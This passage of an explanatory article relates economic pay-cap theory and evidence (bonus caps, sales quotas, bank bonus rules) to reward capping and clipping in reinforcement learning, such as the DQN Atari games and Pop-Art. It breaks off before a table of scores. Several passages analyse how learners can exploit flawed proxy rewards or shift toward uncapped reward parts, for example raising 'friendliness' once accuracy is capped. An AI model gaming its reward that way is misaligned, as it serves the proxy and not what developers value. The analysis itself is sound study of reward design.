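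A KL penalty produces a gradual limit instead of a threshold. With penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of answering carefully by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much more reward the careful answer earns on average. Suppose the reference model answers carefully 1 percent of the time and β is 1. With rewards between 0 and 4, Δ is at most 1.2, so the best policy answers carefully at most 3.2 percent of the time. Halving β raises that maximum to 10 percent.

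### Limited liability and debt

The contract that pays 5 for a high result also gives both sides a reason to manipulate the result when the possible results are worth 0, 4 and 8. After paying the worker, the employer keeps 4 from a middle result but only 3 from a high one, so the employer would gain by reducing a high result to a middle one. The worker could borrow 4, pass off a middle result as a high one, and collect 5.

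Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, ruled out such contracts by requiring that the employer's share never fall as the result improves. He also assumed that both sides are risk-neutral, that the agent has limited liability, and that better results are always stronger evidence of effort. Under these assumptions the best contract is debt. The agent, typically an entrepreneur, owes the investor a fixed amount D and keeps everything above it:

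agent's pay = max(result − D, 0)

In the example, D is 3.33. The worker gets nothing for a low result, 0.67 for a middle one and 4.67 for a high one, which costs the employer 1.67 on average. Debt caps the investor's return at D but does not cap the agent's pay. Innes's result is therefore an argument against capping the agent's pay, at least where his assumptions hold.

### Floors and caps with a risk-averse worker

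Most people dislike risk, and an employer has to compensate them for bearing it. Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, studied general floors and caps for a risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral principal. Without limits on pay, the standard formula for the cheapest way to get a given level of effort is

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · fₑ(x)/f(x)

Here w(x) is pay for result x, and u′ is the value to the worker of one more dollar at that pay. The likelihood ratio fₑ/f is the percentage change in the probability of x as effort rises slightly. The constants λ and μ are set so that the worker accepts the job and chooses the intended effort. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who earns more, so the left side rises with pay, and so pay rises with the evidence of effort.

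When pay has limits, it follows the same formula between them, with new values of λ and μ, and stays at the floor or the cap wherever the formula would go past it. With only a floor, pay is flat up to some threshold and rises after it, as with a stock option or a base salary plus a commission that starts above a quota. In a 2006 working version of the paper, Kadan and Swinkels also point out that a constant floor and cap can be too close together for any incentive to work, as in the three-outcome example.

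This model takes the cap as given. Kadan and Swinkels mention firms that won't let salespeople earn more than their supervisors, and Swedish labor law in the 1980s, which set pay bands for some professions. The theory covers how an employer should set pay under such a cap, but gives no reason to introduce one.

A limit on pay can also hurt the employer even when nobody's pay is at the limit. In one of their illustrations, the best contract without limits would make a salesperson pay the firm $10,000 in a bad period. Once the law forbids negative pay, the firm may prefer to induce a different level of effort, with a contract that never pays less than $20,000. An observer who saw that nobody's pay was near zero might wrongly conclude that the floor had no effect. The same can happen with a cap. The part of the theory that assumes risk aversion is of little use for training, though, because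 a learner has no built-in aversion to risk.

### When a capped bonus is best

Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, asked when Innes's answer reverses. They kept his assumptions of limited liability and risk neutrality, and required that neither side lose from a better result. Pay can then rise by between zero and one dollar for each extra dollar of value, and the employer must choose the levels of value at which it rises.

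Raising the slope of pay at some point gives the agent a stronger reason to get past that point. It also costs the employer more for every result above it, since the increase applies to all of them. Poblete and Spulber call the benefit divided by this cost the critical ratio. In their model the result Π depends on effort a and on a random state θ, such as market demand, where a higher θ gives a better result. The ratio is

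ρ = [f(θ) / (1 − F(θ))] × [Πₐ / Π_θ]

where f(θ) is the probability density of the state, 1 − F(θ) is the chance of a better state, and Πₐ and Π_θ are the increases in the result from a little more effort and a slightly better state. The cheapest contract has a slope of one where this ratio is above some cutoff and zero where it is below. If the ratio rises with the state, the best contract is debt. If it falls, the best contract is a capped bonus, which gives the agent the whole result up to a cap K and K for anything better:

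agent's pay = min(result, K)

When outcomes are discrete, the corresponding ratio is the amount by which work raises the chance of reaching at least a given level, divided by the chance of reaching it when working. In the three-outcome example, the ratio is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the middle result and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the high one. Because the ratio rises with the result, pay should be concentrated on the high result.

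A maintenance technician might face the opposite situation. Suppose the probabilities of low, middle and high output are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 if the technician shirks, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 if the technician works. Working prevents breakdowns, but only strong demand produces high output. The ratio is now 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for middle output and zero for high output.

If working costs 1, as before, and the results are worth 0, 10 and 20, the best contract pays 2.5 for either middle or high output, at an average cost of 2.25. A 25 percent share of the value would give the same incentive at an average cost of 3.0, and debt would cost 5.25, because both pay extra when demand is high. Paying only for middle output would cost just 1.5, but the technician would then want to hold output down whenever demand was high.

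Poblete and Spulber expect debt to be the more common case. A capped bonus can be best only if effort matters most in bad states and better results aren't always stronger evidence of effort. Their result also requires the order of states by critical ratio to be the same at every level of effort.

This argument for a cap is weaker in training. The cap saves an employer from paying for luck, but a developer doesn't pay a model wages. A reward of 5 for high output would leave the technician's incentive unchanged, because work doesn't affect the chance of high output. It would make the policy updates noisier, though, so a developer might still want the cap.

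### The case for linear pay

In the models so far, the agent chooses once, before seeing any results. Real workers usually see how they are doing and adjust. Suppose a salesperson earns $100 per sale, up to $2,000 a month. If she makes 30 sales in one month and 10 in the next, she earns $3,000. If she records ten of the first month's sales in the second, she earns $4,000 for the same 40 sales. A quota that she must meet before earning commission creates the opposite temptation, to bunch sales into one month.

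In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) model an agent who acts repeatedly and can respond to results along the way. The best contract pays a fixed rate for each kind of event every time it occurs. If the employer can observe only a total such as profit, the best pay is a linear function of that total. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the agent's many options for exploiting complicated pay schedules. A fixed rate gives the same incentive whether the month has gone well or badly, so the agent gains nothing by shifting results from one month to another.

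The original proof requires that the agent's attitude to risk not change with wealth and, as Hellwig and Schmidt note, that the technology stay the same over time. Edmans and Gabaix (2008), in *Tractability and Detail-Neutrality in Incentive Contracting*, reach similarly simple contracts without assuming that form of risk aversion or normally distributed noise. In their discrete-time version, the agent acts after seeing the noise in each period. When effort has a monetary cost, pay is linear in output whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

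Another argument for linear pay assumes that the employer knows only some of the actions the agent could take. Dütting and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that under broad conditions a linear contract gives this employer the best guarantee against the unknown actions.

The three-outcome example shows why, with results again worth 0, 4 and 8. Giving the worker half the value means paying 2 for a middle result and 4 for a high one, which leaves the worker 1 after the cost of working. The worker would switch to an unforeseen action only if it brought at least as much, so the action's average result would have to be worth at least 2, and the employer would keep at least 1. The cheaper contract pays 5 for a high result and leaves the worker only 0.5 from working. The worker would then prefer a costless trick that produced a high result slightly more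 than 10 percent of the time and a low one otherwise, which would leave the employer with about 0.3.

With this protection, the wage bill averages 2.0 instead of 1.5. Dütting and colleagues report that with n possible actions, the best linear contract may earn as little as 1/n of the best possible profit. The guarantee is appealing for AI training because learners often find behavior that nobody anticipated, but it depends on paying a share of what the employer actually values. A reward that is linear in a flawed proxy has no such guarantee, because an unforeseen action could raise the proxy while producing nothing of value.

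### Learning which capped contract to offer

An employer who doesn't know the probabilities has to learn them by offering contracts and watching the results. Capping payments makes this manageable. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) explains that without a cap, a learning algorithm may never try payments large enough to find a nearly optimal contract. The usual goal is therefore to find the best contract with payments up to a chosen limit, even though an uncapped contract might do much better.

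Even with a bound, learning can be slow. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) shows that with m possible outcomes, the total loss from learning over T rounds grows in the worst case like T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per round then shrinks like T^(−1/(m+1)), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds with three outcomes and about 2,000 times as many with ten.

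Learning is faster when the problem has more structure. If the agent has only two actions, the incentive depends on a single number, the gap in expected pay between them. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) uses this to reduce the growth rate to T^(2/3), however many outcomes there are. Chen and colleagues instead assume that actions requiring more effort lead to better results and that effort has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. In all of this work, the agent responds perfectly to each contract and only the employer has to learn.

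### When the agent is learning too

A contract that barely induces work is risky with a learner. Paying 5 for a high result leaves the worker indifferent between working and shirking, and economists usually assume that the worker then does what the employer prefers. A learner might settle on shirking instead, because both choices give it the same payoff.

In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) use regret to measure how well an agent learns. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the best single action. They show that an employer who keeps the same strategy throughout can get close to what it would get from an agent that responds perfectly. The shortfall is at most on the order of the square root of the agent's average regret per round, so when the regret is small, the shortfall can still be much larger than the regret.

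The three-outcome example shows how a cap makes this worse. If work beats shirking by a margin d, an agent with average regret r can shirk in at most a fraction r/d of rounds. A cap of 4 allows a margin of up to 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, so an average regret of 0.01 means shirking at most 5 percent of the time. With a cap of 3.4, the margin is at most 0.02, and the same regret allows shirking up to half the time. A developer should set the cap well above the minimum of 3.33, especially since a larger margin doesn't raise the wage bill.

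A different problem arises when the contract can change over time and the agent is a simple learner that favors whichever action has the best average record so far. The principal might pay such a learner well for work at first, then cut the pay while the record still favors working. Lin and Chen prove that the principal can sometimes do much better against these learners than against an agent that always responds perfectly. This advantage almost disappears if the agent has low swap regret, meaning that it could have gained little by consistently replacing any one of its actions with another. Their results cover agents without private information. The results also depend on the regret becoming small, which PPO does not guarantee, and some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid agents never learned to reach the goal.

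Agents that plan ahead require other methods. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, consider a college endowment choosing among fund managers. A linear contract might give a manager 10 percent of any return above an index fund, but the manager would then owe money after a bad year. In their scheme, the endowment keeps a running total of the manager's gains and losses, pays any positive balance at the end, and forgives any negative one. If the endowment also chooses managers by a suitable learning rule, it does nearly as well as if it had offered the best manager a linear contract throughout. The result assumes that managers' effort has increasing costs and that they don't base their strategies on one another's past actions. Setting a floor of zero on the total payment preserves incentives that a floor on each year's payment would weaken,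 much as clipping the whole return in reinforcement learning does less damage than clipping each reward.

In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) simulated small tasks with payments between 0 and 2, in which a planning agent misjudged how its actions would change the environment. The employer had to promise more than it would to a well-informed agent, but it paid less and was better off because the agent overestimated its chances of earning the money. Such a promise would have no effect on a policy-gradient learner, which does not plan.

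## What pay caps have done to managers, salespeople and bankers

People and companies have responded to pay caps in three main ways. Executives may defer profit when it would earn them no bonus that year, but researchers still dispute whether they do so because of a cap. Salespeople ease off as they approach a ceiling, though nobody has separated the ceiling's effect from the effects of the quotas that usually come with it. Banks have replaced capped bonuses with higher salaries, and the evidence for this response is the most consistent of the three.

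### Executives and the timing of profit

Executive bonuses often depend on annual profit, and executives have some control over which year a profit appears in. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, examined how bonus plans affect that choice. The study appeared in a journal the next year, and later researchers usually cite it as Healy (1985). In plans with both a floor and a cap, the company could set aside for bonuses at most

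B = p × min{U′, max{E − L, 0}}

E is the company's reported earnings, L is the floor that earnings must exceed, and p is the share of the excess that goes to bonuses. U′ is the largest excess that counts toward bonuses, so earnings above U = L + U′ don't increase them.

Suppose p is 2 percent, the floor is $100 million and U′ is $50 million, so the bonus reaches its cap when earnings are $150 million. One manager receives the whole bonus and can shift up to $20 million of earnings between this year and next. Before any shift, next year's earnings will be $120 million.

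| This year's profit before any move | Best move | Two-year bonus without it | Two-year bonus with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million (below the floor) | Defer $20 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| $120 million (between floor and cap) | Bring forward $20 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million, all of it this year |
| $170 million (above the cap) | Defer $20 million | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |

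Above the cap, the manager gains by deferring profit, because the last $20 million earns no bonus this year but earns 2 percent next year. A manager too far below the floor to reach a bonus also gains by deferring profit, which accountants call "taking a bath". Between the two limits, the manager prefers to bring profit forward, since a bonus now is worth more than an uncertain one later.

A manager can defer profit by delaying a delivery until the next year, or by charging more factory overhead to goods already sold and less to inventory. Healy looked for signs of these choices in accruals, the difference between reported earnings and cash flow from operations. Deferring profit should lower accruals.

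The sample covered 94 of the largest US industrial companies and 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. A cap applied in 447 of those company-years. Healy sorted the years by whether the company was below the floor, above the cap or in between. Inventory accruals were positive in 80 percent of the years in between, 69 percent of those above the cap and 59 percent of those below the floor. The accruals averaged 2.5 percent of the company's assets in the years in between and 0.8 percent in those above the cap.

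That comparison could be misleading because Healy used cash flow to decide which years were above the cap. An unexpected surge in demand raises cash flow and reduces inventory, so inventory accruals would fall even if the manager had done nothing to lower them. Executives might also smooth profits, shifting some from good years to bad ones, whether or not their bonuses have a cap.

A second test deals with both problems better. Healy divided the years above the cap into ten groups by cash flow and matched each group with years of similar cash flow at companies whose plans had no cap. Accruals were lower at the capped companies in nine of the ten groups. When the cap was not binding, accruals were higher at the capped companies in nine of ten groups, as expected if profit deferred from one year is reported in another. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least nine of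 ten would go in the predicted direction about 1 percent of the time. General smoothing should affect both kinds of company, so it doesn't easily explain these results, but companies with caps might still differ from the others in some way that affects accruals.

Healy found no sign that managers also changed accounting methods, such as how they calculated depreciation, to lower profit when it exceeded the cap. This may be because a company can't easily switch methods every year, but it can change the timing of deliveries and repair bills at the end of each year.

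Managers could also influence the caps themselves. Gulf Oil's plan limited the bonus fund to 10 percent of the dividends the company paid. Healy pointed out that when such a cap limits their bonuses, managers have a reason to pay larger dividends.

### The dispute over Healy's result

Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan repeated Healy's study in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* (1995) and confirmed the effect at the cap but not at the floor. Healy's result at the floor was already the weaker one, because he counted a year as below the floor if reported earnings fell short of it, and low accruals reduce reported earnings. A company with unusually low accruals was therefore more likely to land in that group even if its managers had not manipulated them.

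*Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (Ma and Olson, 2026) reports that even the confirmation at the cap appears only with a measure of accruals that adjusts for what is normal in a company's industry. Holthausen and colleagues didn't find the higher accruals that Healy reported for years when the cap was not binding.

Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) disagreed more fundamentally, finding that managers below the floor raised reported profit instead of taking a bath. They concluded that executives were smoothing. Executives who smooth would also hold profit back in very good years, when caps bind, so low accruals above a cap can't show by themselves that the cap caused them. A 1999 study by Guidry, Leone and Rock supported Healy. In the business units of one large conglomerate, accruals were higher between the floor and the cap than on either side. Unit managers have fewer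 stock-based incentives, which makes the effect of the bonus plan easier to isolate, but they have less influence over a company's accounts than its top executives do.

In a draft paper, Ma and Olson try to avoid accruals by looking at tax. US companies estimate their full-year tax rate in each quarterly report, and tax is among the last accounts they close. If a company has a pre-tax profit of $200 million and its third-quarter estimate was 25 percent, it should report $150 million after tax. Raising the rate to 27 percent in the fourth quarter would lower that to $146 million. Applying the third-quarter rate gives an estimate of what profit would have been without the last-minute change, based on the company's own figures instead of its industry's.

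Ma and Olson compared changes in companies' tax rates with the terms of their chief executives' bonus contracts. Companies that missed the bonus threshold tended to raise their tax rate, which is consistent with making a bad year look worse so that later profits look better. Companies in the bonus range tended to lower it, almost entirely where the contract paid a lump sum for reaching the threshold. Ma and Olson found no evidence that companies above the bonus maximum raised the rate to save profit for later. Stock-based pay seemed to matter more for those companies.

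Ma and Olson found an effect at the floor and none at the cap, the reverse of what Holthausen and colleagues found. Contracts have changed since Healy's sample, and boards can now adjust a bonus after the fact, which makes deferring income less rewarding. Ma and Olson's sample is also small and covers only one account, so a chief executive who left the tax rate alone could still have delayed a shipment. Healy's matched comparison is still reasonable evidence that caps led managers to defer income under older plans, but it is unclear whether caps have that effect under current ones.

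### Salespeople near a ceiling

Misra and Nair (2009), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, studied 87 salespeople over three years at a large US maker of contact lenses. Daljord, Misra and Nair (2015), in *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*, describe the pay plan. Each salesperson received a monthly salary and a quarterly commission on sales above a quota and below a ceiling:

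commission = β × max{min(Q, b) − a, 0}

Q is the quarter's sales, a is the quota, b is the ceiling and β is the commission rate. As in a bonus plan with a floor and a cap, pay is flat below the quota, rises with sales between the quota and the ceiling, and is flat again above the ceiling. The sales count reset to zero every quarter. The company could change the quota in response to past sales, so good performance could lead to a harder target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

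As with a monthly cap on commission, a salesperson near the ceiling can earn more by waiting until the next quarter to book an order, if she expects to finish that quarter between the quota and the ceiling. Waiting also avoids giving the company a reason to raise her quota.

The company couldn't pay for effort directly. It could count visits to doctors' offices, but a salesperson could check in with the receptionist and leave. Misra and Nair inferred effort from sales. Demand for contact lenses is not very seasonal, and prices were fairly stable and outside the salespeople's control, so regular swings in one person's sales within a quarter probably reflected changes in effort.

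In their model, each salesperson chooses effort e every month by looking ahead:

V(Q, a, I) = max over e of { E[W] − r·Var[W] − d·e²/2 + ρ·E[V(Q′, a′, I′)] }

V is the value of the salesperson's position, W is the month's pay, r and d measure the salesperson's dislike of risk and of effort, and ρ is the discount factor. I is the number of months since the quarter began, and the primes mark next month's values. The full model also lets the salesperson quit. Early in the quarter, a sale below the quota adds nothing to W but raises V by bringing the quota closer. At the ceiling, another sale adds nothing to this quarter's pay and may raise next quarter's quota. The researchers first estimated how each person's effort varied with distance from the quota. They then found the values of r and d that would make that pattern the person's best choice, and used them to simulate other pay plans.

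Salespeople who were close to the ceiling, or too far from the quota to reach it, sold less until the next quarter began. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives*, the pattern was regular enough to predict a person's sales for the rest of a quarter. Some of the missing sales may only have been postponed, which costs the company little compared with losing them. In an article by Rigoglioso (2011), Nair explains that people who have already made their quota may postpone further sales, while those with no hope of making it may postpone their effort.

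The company introduced a new plan without quotas at the start of 2009, after modifying the researchers' proposal. Revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $0.98 million a month, and Misra and Nair report that salespeople's behavior changed as the model had predicted. The country's recession at the time probably reduced the gain.

No group of salespeople lost the ceiling but kept the quota, so lifting the ceiling could account for much of the 9 percent or almost none of it. Dropping the quota let salespeople earn commission without first reaching a target, and the company could no longer ratchet it up. Rigoglioso credits the removal of quotas and doesn't mention the ceiling.

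Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, estimated a similar model for a different sales force, whose pay plan was built around bonuses. They found that commissions for sales beyond the quota helped keep the best performers productive after they had reached it. A cap at the quota would remove those commissions, so it should mainly reduce the sales of the people who sell most.

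### Bankers' bonuses in the laboratory

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators blamed bonuses for encouraging bankers to gamble. A trader who shares in gains but not in losses profits from risk even when the bank doesn't. In 2014 the European Union and the United Kingdom capped variable pay at 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent with shareholder approval, for bank staff whose decisions create significant risk. The United Kingdom removed its cap in October 2023, so the British evidence comes from before then.

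*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment at the Bank of England that tested the idea. Participants first chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then acted as investment managers for an imaginary bank and could earn real bonuses under one of three randomly assigned schemes. The first paid a bonus proportional to any positive return, and the second did the same up to a cap. Under the third, called malus, participants lost the bonus if the investment failed in the following period.

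People on the proportional scheme took more risk than they had with their own inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk investments less often than the proportional group. But when a bonus also required a high return, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

A target can cancel the effect of a cap. In an example with invented numbers, one investment returns 5 for certain, while another has a 40 percent chance of returning 20 and otherwise loses 10.

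| | Safe investment | Risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| Average return to the bank | 5 | 2 |
| Average bonus equal to any positive return | 5 | 8 |
| Average bonus with a cap of 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Average bonus with a cap of 10 and a target of 8 | 0 | 4 |

With the cap, the safe investment is better for both the manager and the bank. Adding the target of 8 makes the risky investment better for the manager again, because the safe return can never reach it. The cap is unchanged, but the manager now earns the same bonus for every return that meets the target and no bonus for any return below it.

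Pay that depends on beating other people can work in the same way. If everyone else takes the safe investment, a person can beat them only by taking the risky one. In 2020 Harris, Tanaka and Soane reported a second experiment, in which 253 participants were paid either for their own results or for their results relative to peers. When pay depended on their own results, a cap and a malus both reduced risk-taking. Relative pay led people to take more risk and significantly weakened both effects. Participants took less risk when the bonus also depended on their team avoiding a loss.

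The first experiment also tested effort. Participants could reveal extra investment options by doing simple but tedious arithmetic. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues report in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* that nearly 20 percent of the capped group didn't attempt a single calculation, compared with 9 percent of the proportional group and 7 percent of the malus group. They call this some evidence that a cap discourages effort, and note that a cap could backfire at a real bank if bankers screened projects less carefully. Because the stakes were small and nobody's career depended on the outcome, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

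### How banks kept total pay up

In the laboratory, the cap limited the whole bonus. The law limited only the ratio of variable to fixed pay, so a bank could allow a larger bonus by paying a larger salary. The participation constraint gave banks a reason to do that. A banker who can earn a total of T elsewhere will stay only if salary F and expected bonus B together come to about T. If the bonus can be at most k times the salary, the salary has to be at least

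F = T / (1 + k)

Suppose a banker on a salary of $250,000 expects a bonus of $750,000, three times the salary, and could earn $1 million at a hedge fund, which the rule doesn't cover. Under a limit of 200 percent, the bank can keep the total at $1 million by raising the salary to about $333,000 and cutting the bonus to $667,000. Under a limit of 100 percent, the salary and bonus would each be $500,000. A banker who dislikes risk might accept a slightly lower total because more of it is certain.

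Banks did much the same in practice. *Does the bonus cap work?*, by Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, reviews a 2018 study by Colonnello and others of top executives at EU banks. For executives whose bonuses had been above the new limit, fixed pay rose enough after 2014 to leave total pay unaffected. The banks also kept their best executives, as one would expect if their total pay still matched what they could earn elsewhere.

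Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) found the same response in a larger group of staff at major UK banks between 2014 and 2019. When someone's bonus came close to the limit of 200 percent of salary, their salary grew faster over the next year and their bonus grew more slowly. Their total pay grew about as fast as that of colleagues unaffected by the cap, which suggests that the bank had shifted pay from bonus to salary and not simply rewarded good work. Only about 4 percent of bonus recipients were near the 200 percent limit in a given year. The 100 percent limit seemed to make little difference, and about a third of the staff had bonuses above it.

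None of this research clearly shows whether the rule reduced risk-taking by individual bankers, because suitable data are hard to get. Colonnello and colleagues found that the risk-adjusted performance of EU banks got worse after 2014, possibly because executives had less reason to perform well. Thanassoulis (2012) had warned that moving pay from bonuses into salaries makes a bank more likely to fail, because salaries are harder to cut in a bad year.

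A cap on the total reward from risk might work better, but the bank would still control the rest of the contract. If a government is likely to rescue a bank, the bank's shareholders may want its staff to gamble. Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2018) showed that such a bank can restore the incentive to gamble with a bonus that rises more than proportionally with returns to shareholders, and that a bonus cap doesn't prevent this.

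### Which responses need an agent who plans

Performing only well enough to reach the cap takes no foresight. But a learner doesn't value leisure, so its performance above the cap will fall only if something else, such as a KL penalty, lowers it.

A ceiling on a quarter's total is more complicated, because the salespeople eased off when they knew how close they were to it. A policy can do the same only if its observations give some indication of the total so far. Otherwise it has to behave the same way however close the ceiling is.

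Executives who defer profit have to look ahead, since they must expect it to earn a bonus later. A policy-gradient learner can reach a similar result by trial and error. For example, clipping each reward at 1 gives a route with two rewards of 2 a total of 2 and a route with a single reward of 10 a total of 1, so training would favor the route that spreads rewards out.

The learner doesn't need to understand the cap, but the algorithm has to credit the first step with the reward that follows. With a discount factor of zero, both routes would be worth 1 after clipping, so training would favor neither. Unlike an executive, who can carry profit into next year, the learner can't move a reward into another episode.

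The banks planned the switch from bonuses to salary, and they made it because bankers could leave. A model in training can't leave, but it can shift toward an uncapped part of its reward without any planning. If a developer adds a capped score for accuracy to an uncapped score for friendliness, only friendliness can raise the reward once accuracy has reached its cap. The banking studies aren't direct evidence about that kind of substitution, because the employers changed the mix of pay, rather than the bankers.

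## Clipping each reward in the Atari games

The contact-lens company limited what a salesperson could earn in a quarter. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games in the 2010s instead limited the size of each reward, but not how many rewards a program could collect. This clipping let them use the same training settings for very different games, but in some games it changed which way of playing was best.

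### One learning rate for many games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the screen image and the change in score after each action. A neural network predicts the discounted return of every possible action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest prediction. To train the network, the algorithm compares its prediction for the chosen action with a target:

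Y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest prediction for the next situation. A larger gap between prediction and target produces a larger update.

The right learning rate therefore depends on the size of a game's scores. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so a rate that suits Pong could ruin the network's training in Ms. Pac-Man. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the problem is worse in the network's lower layers. Both the error and the top-layer weights that carry it downward grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples those layers' updates.

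To use a single learning rate for all seven games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They measured the program's performance by the real game scores. They acknowledged that the program could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones and might play worse as a result. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version of DQN clipped both the rewards and the prediction errors to between −1 and 1.

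Because Atari scores change by whole numbers, clipping each change to between -1 and 1 keeps only its sign. (Clipping would leave a fractional reward of 0.1 unchanged, whereas taking its sign would raise it to 1.) The agent then maximizes how often its score goes up minus how often it goes down, with later changes discounted. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes the rewards as partly unobservable, since the agent sees rewards of 1 and 1,000 as the same even when they lead to very different situations in the game.

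### Four ghosts and five pellets

In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 10 points. Four ghosts eaten in a row are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

| | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four ghosts | 3,000 | 4 |
| Five pellets | 50 | 5 |

The ghosts bring 60 times as many points, but the clipped reward favors the pellets.

Eating a ghost still earns a reward after clipping, so an agent would gain by eating one right beside it, but chasing a ghost takes time. Suppose catching the 1,600-point ghost takes ten decisions, and the agent could instead eat a pellet on every second decision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ghost is worth about 1,450 points and the pellets about 47 in total. After clipping, the ghost is worth about 0.9 and the pellets about 4.7.

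*Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) reports that agents trained on clipped rewards ate pellets but never chased ghosts. An agent trained without clipping, using a method called Pop-Art to keep learning stable, chased the ghosts and scored higher.

### A ceiling on each event and none on the total

A company could create the same incentive by paying a 5 percent commission capped at $50 per order. A salesperson would earn $50 for one $10,000 order but $500 for ten $1,000 orders. She could earn more by splitting a large order into ten invoices, or by neglecting large customers for small ones. She would have no reason to ease off late in the quarter, though, because she would still earn a commission on each new order.

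A ceiling on the total works the other way. If c is the ceiling and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards, the two schemes pay

per event: min(r₁, c) + min(r₂, c) + …
in total: min(r₁ + r₂ + …, c)

Splitting a payoff into smaller ones cannot raise the clipped total. But if c is 1 and scores are whole numbers that never fall, the clipped total would depend only on whether the agent had scored, so the agent would have no incentive to continue after its first point.

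An Atari agent usually can't split a reward the way the salesperson splits an invoice, because the game's rules fix how many points each event brings. It can only choose which events to pursue. Designers who write their own reward function choose how to divide the reward, and with a per-event ceiling, that choice can change the total. Clipping would reduce a robot's single reward of 10 for delivering a parcel to 1, but would leave the full 10 if the designer gave 1 for each of ten stages of the delivery.

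Some Atari agents also have a limit on the return they can predict, which is the discounted total of future rewards. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses C51, an algorithm that predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns, set between −10 and 10 in this paper. C51 treats any higher return as 10. With rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, scoring about once every ten decisions brings the return to around 10, and scoring on every decision would bring it to 100. In a game with frequent rewards, C51 could therefore assign the same value to good play and much better play. The limit applies only to future rewards, so rewards already collected don't count toward it, as they would toward a quarterly cap on incentive pay.

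A time limit can also restrict the total. In Atlantis, a good player can keep playing indefinitely, so *ANO* (2026), which compares several training algorithms, ends each episode after 27,000 steps.

### How Pop-Art works

Pop-Art, from van Hasselt and colleagues, leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the targets. It keeps a running mean μ of the targets and a running mean ν of their squares, and their spread is σ = √(ν − μ²). The top layer of the network computes w·h + b, where h is the output of the layers below. Multiplying by σ and adding μ converts this into a prediction in points. When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm takes three steps:

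1. It updates the statistics, with β setting how fast they change: μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY and ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY². These give a new spread, σ_new.
2. It adjusts the top layer so that every prediction in points stays exactly the same: w_new = (σ/σ_new)·w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It trains the network toward the normalized target, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

Suppose the mean is 10, the spread is 5 and β is 0.1, and a target of 1,600 arrives. The normalized target would be 318 under the old mean and spread, enough to cause a very large update. Step 1 raises the mean to 169 and the spread to 477, which reduces the normalized target to 3.

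Step 2 preserves what the network has already learned. Before the large target arrived, an output of 0.4 meant 0.4 × 5 + 10 = 12 points. With the new statistics, the same output would mean 360 points, so Step 2 changes it to −0.33, which still means 12 points.

The absolute value of the normalized target can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), however large the game's rewards are. This limit is 3 when β is 0.1 and about 100 when β is 0.0001. Extreme targets stay within it because each one shifts the mean toward itself and increases the spread before the network trains on it.

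Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the second step separately. They trained a small network to output the values of binary numbers up to 1,023, and inserted 65,535 once every thousand examples. Without the second step, each of these outliers disturbed the predictions for the smaller numbers. The network learned much better with the full method.

Pop-Art shifts and rescales the whole predicted return, so the action with the highest predicted return stays the same. Four ghosts are still worth 60 times as much as five pellets.

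### What Pop-Art did to the scores

The researchers then trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. One version clipped rewards and prediction errors, another clipped neither, and a third used Pop-Art instead of clipping. They compared the typical size of the gradients, which determine the updates, across games. Excluding the most extreme games, this size varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, so no single learning rate could have suited every game. It varied by a factor of nearly 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

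These are the average scores in nine of the games:

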